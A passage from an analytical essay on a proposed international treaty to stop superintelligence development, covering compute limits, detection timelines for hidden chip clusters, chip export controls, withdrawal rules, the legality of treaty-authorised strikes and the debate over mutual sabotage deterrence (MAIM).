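The count of researchers also assumes that people, rather than AI models, do the research. The draft allows existing models to keep running. Scher and colleagues accept that a model able to automate much of AI development would also require controls on inference, which they describe as more invasive. They wrote in 2025 that their plan would probably suffice if governments adopted it soon, but that progress could make it inadequate. Models released before a treaty takes effect would be exempt from the training limits, and each new generation is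 better at the work the treaty would forbid.

### How long a hidden cluster would need

A calculation shows how much time members would have to respond. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose that 40% of this is useful, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and that the chips run without interruption. Then

time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

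For 16 chips this gives about 156 million seconds, or five years. The table uses the draft's price of roughly $31,000 per chip and leaves out buildings and electricity.

| Chips | Cost of chips | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned above this) | Share of the 10²⁴ run completed in five days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 18 days | 5 years | 0.3% |
| 100 | $3 million | 3 days | 9.5 months | 1.7% |
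| 1,000 | $31 million | 7 hours | 29 days | 17% |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | All of it |

The 16-chip limit looks sensible on these figures. An owner of 16 chips could commit a violation in under three weeks by passing 10²² FLOP without approval, but would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. Training at lower precision could roughly halve these times, and breakdowns would lengthen them.

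A thousand chips, by contrast, would draw perhaps 1.4 megawatts with their cooling, about as much as 1,000 American homes, so they would fit in an ordinary industrial building and might not stand out in a city's electricity records. Suppose a foreign intelligence service notices the building ten days after training begins and its government sends an inquiry at once. The reply is due on day 15, when the run is half finished. If the host denies the violation and inspectors take five more days to get inside, the run is 69% complete when they arrive. If the host delays them until the run ends on day 29, it can show them idle machines.

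Sanctions are much slower. The second round of sanctions over the Salisbury poisoning came 17 months after the attack, and 56 chips could have reached 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. A cluster of about 5,800 chips would reach the same total within the five days allowed for a reply.

On this timetable nearly every serious case would count as "time-sensitive", and *Article XII* lets members skip the milder steps in such cases. An exception meant for emergencies could therefore become the normal procedure.

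But the end of the run is a poor measure of when the danger arrives. Companies trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP well before the draft was written, and the drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows what level is dangerous. 1,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, 100 times the limit. If the dangerous level is that high, members have time for inquiries, inspections and even slow sanctions, and an attack in the first month would be hard to defend as a last resort.

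Continued research would shorten those eight years to less than three if the computing power required kept falling threefold a year. The violator's fastest route to the equivalent of today's 10²⁶ model would be to wait about two years for better algorithms and then train for 11 months. This is close to a worst case, because a secret laboratory cut off from other researchers would probably improve its methods more slowly. Whether there is enough time for a patient response therefore depends on the research ban, the part of the treaty that inspectors are least able to check.

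### Responding to ambiguous signs

Most evidence of a violation would be ambiguous. A missing shipment of 1,000 chips might have been smuggled for profit, a warehouse with a large electricity bill might be used to mine cryptocurrency, and a researcher who stops publishing may have retired.

Members could respond to such signs with a temporary freeze, which has no good equivalent in biology. The accused state would switch off the chips in question until inspectors arrived, pausing the timeline in the table above. At a rental price of about $2 per chip per hour, idling 1,000 chips for ten days would cost roughly $480,000. The accuser could pay that without much difficulty if the suspicion proved unfounded. A violator could save its partly trained model and resume later, so inspectors would also need to examine the stored data before lifting the freeze.

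A freeze requires the accusers to know where the chips are and the accused state to cooperate. That state may refuse for an innocent reason, such as keeping foreigners from seeing unrelated military work. Under the BWC, a party that turns visitors away breaks no rule. But if an AI treaty obliges members to admit inspectors, refusing is itself a violation that everyone can observe, and other members could take countermeasures without first proving what was in the building.

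The members could match their next steps to the size of the suspected cluster. If it had 100 chips, they would have months to compare intelligence and negotiate access, and could delay public accusations. If it had 10,000, an inquiry would be useless unless the freeze began the same day. It would make sense to agree on these timetables in advance, because a government improvising during a three-day training run is likely to do either nothing or something drastic.

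Signs of forbidden research deserve more patience, because an interview that goes badly is weak evidence and the harm from an idea usually comes later, when someone uses it to train a model. Members could ask for more interviews or monitor the laboratory's access to chips. Attacking the laboratory would make little sense, because the researchers could have copied their work elsewhere, and killing scientists on suspicion of forbidden research would be very hard to justify as proportionate.

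### A veto for the founders

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a finding it disliked, much as a permanent member can in the Security Council. They are also the states most able to violate the treaty, since they have the most chips and researchers. The Council would work well against a small country but fail when the United States or China was the violator, and those cases matter most.

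Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting where power lies. They think the treaty needs both countries, and that a small council could change its rules quickly as the technology changed. Other states with significant power or influence over AI development could join later. Washington and Beijing would each be unlikely to sign if other countries could outvote them on inspections of their own laboratories. Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and the same month Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

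The draft partly compensates by letting each founder check on the other independently. If a finding were blocked, the United States would still have its satellites, its informants and whatever its inspectors had seen. The Krasnoyarsk dispute suggests that two rivals who watch each other closely can sometimes settle a violation without a council, if each still wants something from the other.

The veto could, however, stop joint penalties without stopping an attack. China could block a Council order requiring it to surrender chips, but not an American Protective Action, because *Article XII* requires no vote. The United States could still impose its own sanctions, but joint penalties are the ones that might work without a war. The review afterwards would have the same defect, since the attacking state would sit on the body that judged the attack.

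A different voting rule could at least protect the inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. A council of two could adopt a similar rule, under which an inspection proceeds unless both members object. The accused could then no longer use its vote to prevent a finding of fact, but it could still refuse to let inspectors in. Members of the chemical treaty have also been so reluctant to test the procedure that none has ever requested a challenge inspection.

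## How an AI treaty binding only some states would deal with the rest

Egypt, Israel and Syria have stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention for half a century without making it worthless to its members. Holdouts would be a bigger problem for an AI treaty, because its supporters think one project anywhere could kill everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke similarly puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest, Scher and colleagues estimate that the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years.

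By these rough estimates, members would have perhaps two years to slow everyone else down if China joined the treaty, but only a few months if it did not. China would then be the main outsider, and it would have its own chip industry.

### Denying outsiders the chips

Members could control the supply of AI chips with only a few partners, as long as these included the countries where the main suppliers are based. According to MIRI, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the memory the chips need. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories in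 the world make the processors.

Taiwan has the most important chip factories, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. The IAEA gets around the same problem by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

Under the MIRI draft, only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they would stop selling these chips and the machines that make them to non-members. Checks on data-centre customers are meant to stop non-members from renting computing power instead. MIRI suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, because companies there could otherwise undercut competitors that have to pay for monitoring. Countries that joined would get supervised access to computing power, and poorer ones would also get technical help and have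 some of their costs covered.

Most of these measures are retorsion, so members could use them against an outsider that had broken no promise. A ban on selling chips or buying AI services might conflict with world trade rules, but members would presumably rely on the exception for essential security interests.

The offer of supervised computing power should appeal to a government that wants AI for its hospitals and banks, but it has little to offer one that wants superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that accompanies the draft, expect few governments to want superintelligence once they understand the danger. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, points out that even North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons, because it does not want to destroy itself. But North Korea built those weapons despite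 heavy sanctions, and an AI treaty has to stop governments from building superintelligence in the first place.

### How outsiders could get round the controls

A state outside the treaty would keep the chips it already had and would have no duty to declare them. Scher thinks large data centres are easy to find because they use as much electricity as a town, but he is much less sure that small ones can be found, even in countries that cooperate.

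Smugglers could supply more. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s working together, they could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five hours. A treaty that included China would probably face less smuggling, because the government of the biggest buyer would be trying to stop it. But the estimate shows how many chips can get past one determined government's export controls.

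MIRI expects outsiders' chips to wear out and become obsolete. Better algorithms counteract this by letting the surviving chips do more. Suppose an outsider loses a tenth of its chips to failure each year and cannot replace them. The table shows how long better algorithms would take to make the remaining chips as useful as 100 times the original stock.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Time to a hundredfold gain |
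|---|---|
| 10% | Never |
| 30% | 29 years |
| 50% | 15 years |
| 100% | 8 years |
| 200% (the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite) | 4.6 years |

Denying chips to outsiders therefore gains decades only if research slows a great deal. It probably would, because a country with few chips can run few experiments, and MIRI thinks such a country would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. An outsider that could read research published in member countries, or hire the people who did it, would need less time.

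Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. A state outside the treaty that recruited 50 of those few hundred would gain a lot. The draft therefore forbids members to fund, teach, host or otherwise assist banned research anywhere. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to move into safer work and threatening those who carry on abroad with arrest. A state can usually prosecute its own citizens for what they do abroad, but it would struggle to justify prosecuting a foreigner for research that is legal where it takes place. It also could not easily stop a researcher from emigrating, since human rights law protects the right to leave a country, with exceptions such as national security.

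States outside the treaty also make it harder to sustain. Members have to pay to monitor them, and companies in member countries will complain about competitors that face no limits. MIRI concedes that if members discover a project outside the treaty and doubt that they can stop it, they may abandon the treaty and join the race.

### Finke's four months' notice

Finke's rule for leaving an AI treaty addresses members' fear of being overtaken by an outsider. He imagines one that was well behind but has now bought enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. Members should be able to leave the treaty in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and the fastest anyone has completed a leading AI data centre is about four months. He therefore recommends four months' notice, which is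 shorter than in most treaties and falls at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites.

The margin is thinner than it looks, because the members have to notice the building site before they can give notice. If both sides start training as soon as they can, then

outsider's head start = time until discovery + notice period − construction time

| Notice period | Discovery | Four-month construction | Twelve-month construction |
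|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | At once | Both start together | Member starts 8 months earlier |
| 4 months | After 2 months | Outsider starts 2 months earlier | Member starts 6 months earlier |
| 12 months | At once | Outsider starts 8 months earlier | Both start together |
| 12 months | After 2 months | Outsider starts 10 months earlier | Outsider starts 2 months earlier |

A member with better algorithms could start a little later. But four months is about the longest notice that protects members against the fastest builder, and only if they spot the site immediately.

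The argument also depends on a high limit, roughly equal to what a single American data centre contributes to training a leading model today. In an existing building, 1,000 chips would be enough to exceed the MIRI draft's much lower limit. Finke also assumes that members cannot reliably prevent or predict an outsider's chip purchases. If they could keep chips from outsiders, they would have more warning and less need for a short notice period. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

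Scher and colleagues want 12 months' notice for a different reason. Their draft would require a departing state to use that year to hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment, so that it would leave without the hardware to compete in AI development. A government that left because it feared an outsider would have given up that hardware while still facing the outsider. The draft relies on members to stop the outsider, by force if necessary, while Finke plans for the possibility that they can't or won't.

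### Protective Actions against members

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets a member sabotage, seize or bomb a superintelligence project in any country, including countries that have not joined the treaty. Countries that have joined have at least agreed to this in advance. States can generally consent to acts that would otherwise be unlawful, as when a government invites foreign troops to help it fight rebels.

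States sometimes give this kind of consent years in advance, by treaty. The African Union's founding treaty of 2000 allows the Union to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty under which Britain, Greece and Turkey each reserved a right to "take action" to restore the arrangements the treaty had set up. Turkey cited that right when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and the UN Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention.

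International law limits what a treaty can authorise. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty, and the Charter bans the use of force. Most lawyers also regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, and a treaty that conflicts with such a norm is void. Defenders of Article XII could reply that force a state has agreed to is not force against it, so there is no conflict.

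That reply is convincing only while the state still consents. A government that learns bombers are on their way to its data centre will almost certainly object. Lawyers disagree about whether a state can irrevocably consent to the use of force against it. If it can't, an attack over its objection would violate the UN Charter, which prevails over the AI treaty even if the objection itself violates that treaty.

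States generally act at their own risk if they attack by mistake, but they may agree to a different rule. If the advance consent is valid, a member that mistakenly bombed another member's data centre on credible evidence would have acted lawfully towards that member. The draft makes such evidence easier to find by presuming that unauthorised AI development above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. The consent would not cover an attack based on evidence that was not credible.

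Members that promise not to retaliate can validly give up their right to impose sanctions. It is less clear that they can give up self-defence, which the UN Charter calls an "inherent" right. Article 103 of the Charter does not settle this, because it ranks obligations and does not mention rights.

### Protective Actions against outsiders

A state that never joined the treaty has not consented to an attack or promised not to retaliate. It can also ask its allies for help. Suppose Russia joined the treaty and Belarus did not. If the United States bombed a Belarusian data centre, Russia would be bound by two conflicting promises, one to the other members not to treat the strike as a provocation and one to Belarus to defend it.

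The attacker would have to justify the strike under the UN Charter. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence in Article 51, arguing that the speed and scale of the danger may require acting first. But training a model is not an armed attack, and they mainly fear an accident. In a 2003 case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice asked whether the attacks the United States complained of had been aimed at that country. A laboratory that lost control of its model would not have aimed an attack at anyone. The self-defence argument would be stronger against a government that planned to conquer its rivals with superintelligence, though the attacker would still have to show that the conquest was imminent.

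The court also treated the need for self-defence as an objective test that makes no allowance for what the attacker believed. If a state outside the treaty were attacked and turned out to be innocent, that would therefore count against the attacker, even if the evidence had looked good.

Necessity, a separate excuse in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, fits an accidental danger better. A state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the state owed the obligation. In March 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker wrecked off Cornwall, to burn its remaining oil, and no government protested. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain.

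However, few experts would call extinction from AI certain, and the *Torrey Canyon* was an abandoned wreck outside any country's territory. Necessity also cannot excuse breaching a peremptory norm. It might excuse disrupting a training run without destroying anything, but hardly an air strike on a foreign city.

Seizing chips on their way to an outsider would raise problems too. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, a freighter carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen. The United States let the ship continue because no rule prohibited the sale. Members could stop their own ships from carrying chips, but they would normally need another country's permission to search a ship flying that country's flag.

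The Security Council could remove many of these doubts by authorising force or by ordering every state to observe the training limits. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, such an order would prevail over outside states' obligations under other treaties. With their own two votes, the United States and China would need seven more and no veto from Britain, France or Russia.

Scher and colleagues cite Security Council Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The resolution, adopted after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, imposed sanctions but did not authorise force. It is a much better precedent for going to the Council than for bombing a former member without the Council's approval.

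### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system that could work without a treaty. They expect that if one great power tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

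A rival would start with covert sabotage of the AI project. If the project continued, the rival would move on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to stop. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such threats are credible because large data centres are hard to hide or bury and most AI companies have poor security. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual sabotage may be the default outcome, and that it would be stable only if each side could both see the other's projects well enough and disrupt them.

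Critics doubt both conditions. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government may not see how far a rival has progressed, and that a sudden advance could surprise it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks a recursion might finish before anyone could respond. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he also finds the proposal circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections a government would not know when to carry out the threat.

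Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise red line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is limited because a blackout is obvious when it happens, while automated research could increase gradually inside a company, without a clear starting date that a rival could identify.

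A second dispute is about what sabotage achieves. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier copy. In the war games he has seen, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them.

How long sabotage delays a project depends heavily on how much work each attack destroys. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work and rivals sabotage it every six months. If each attack destroys two months of work, the project takes 34 months. If each destroys five, it takes nine and a half years. If each destroys everything done since the last attack, the project never finishes. Moderately effective sabotage therefore causes little delay, but very effective sabotage could delay a project as long as some proposed treaties would.

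Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise the problem that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it, so it might as well go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that going ahead would leave the government worse off than giving up, because it would have to spend money protecting the project, and its refusal to negotiate would convince rivals that harsher measures were justified. They also say that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a determined rival or steers it towards less dangerous methods.

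*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since they are only months apart. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would see the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja think recursive AI improvement could turn a small lead into a huge one, and that spies and military hackers would prepare for it as part of their ordinary work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the main governments already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms would probably make it temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, since they hope MAIM will hold for some years until states can build something more reliable.

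Without a treaty, developing superintelligence breaks no specific rule of international law, so sabotaging a rival's project would not qualify as a countermeasure. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and they expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger. The UN Charter currently bans both the use and the threat of force, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government could lawfully warn a rival that it would stop selling it chips, but a warning that it would bomb a data centre would be much harder to defend.

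MAIM is closer to a treaty than it first appears. Abecassis would move the red lines back to chip factories and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. Both sides would therefore count chips, and they disagree mainly about whether governments would accept this before they started threatening one another.

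### Telling denial, inducement and threat apart

A state outside the treaty might not build dangerous AI because it lacks the chips, prefers the benefits of joining, fears an attack or doesn't want superintelligence, and its restraint alone would not show which. Lack of chips is likely to be enough to explain restraint in most countries, because they make no advanced chips and own few. The benefits of joining probably matter most to countries that already host large data centres and want to keep them. Threats would then have to deter only the few governments that have both the chips and the ambition to build superintelligence.

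Members could test whether chip controls stop outside countries from getting chips before relying on them. They could pay investigators to order 1,000 controlled chips through middlemen in several of those countries, then record how many arrived and at what price. If an H100 sold for $35,000 on the black market and $31,000 legally, that would show the controls had almost no effect. A black-market price of $300,000 would suggest that chips were scarce. Prices are a better guide than the number of chips customs officers seize, because seizures can rise when smuggling grows or when enforcement improves.

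Members could measure the effect of inducements by offering supervised computing power to different groups of countries at different times, which limited capacity might force them to do anyway. If countries tended to join soon after receiving their own offer, and not when the coalition tightened its sanctions on everyone, the offer was probably the reason.

The best evidence on whether threats work would come from non-member states that already had thousands of chips and had turned down the offer. If such a government stopped large training runs after a private warning, members would still need to know whether it had moved the work to smaller, hidden sites, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme after the Osirak raid. A government that stopped because it feared superintelligence, rather than the threat, would have no reason to do that. It would also give up research that foreign spies could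 not detect, though members would probably learn this only from a defector or the government's own archives.
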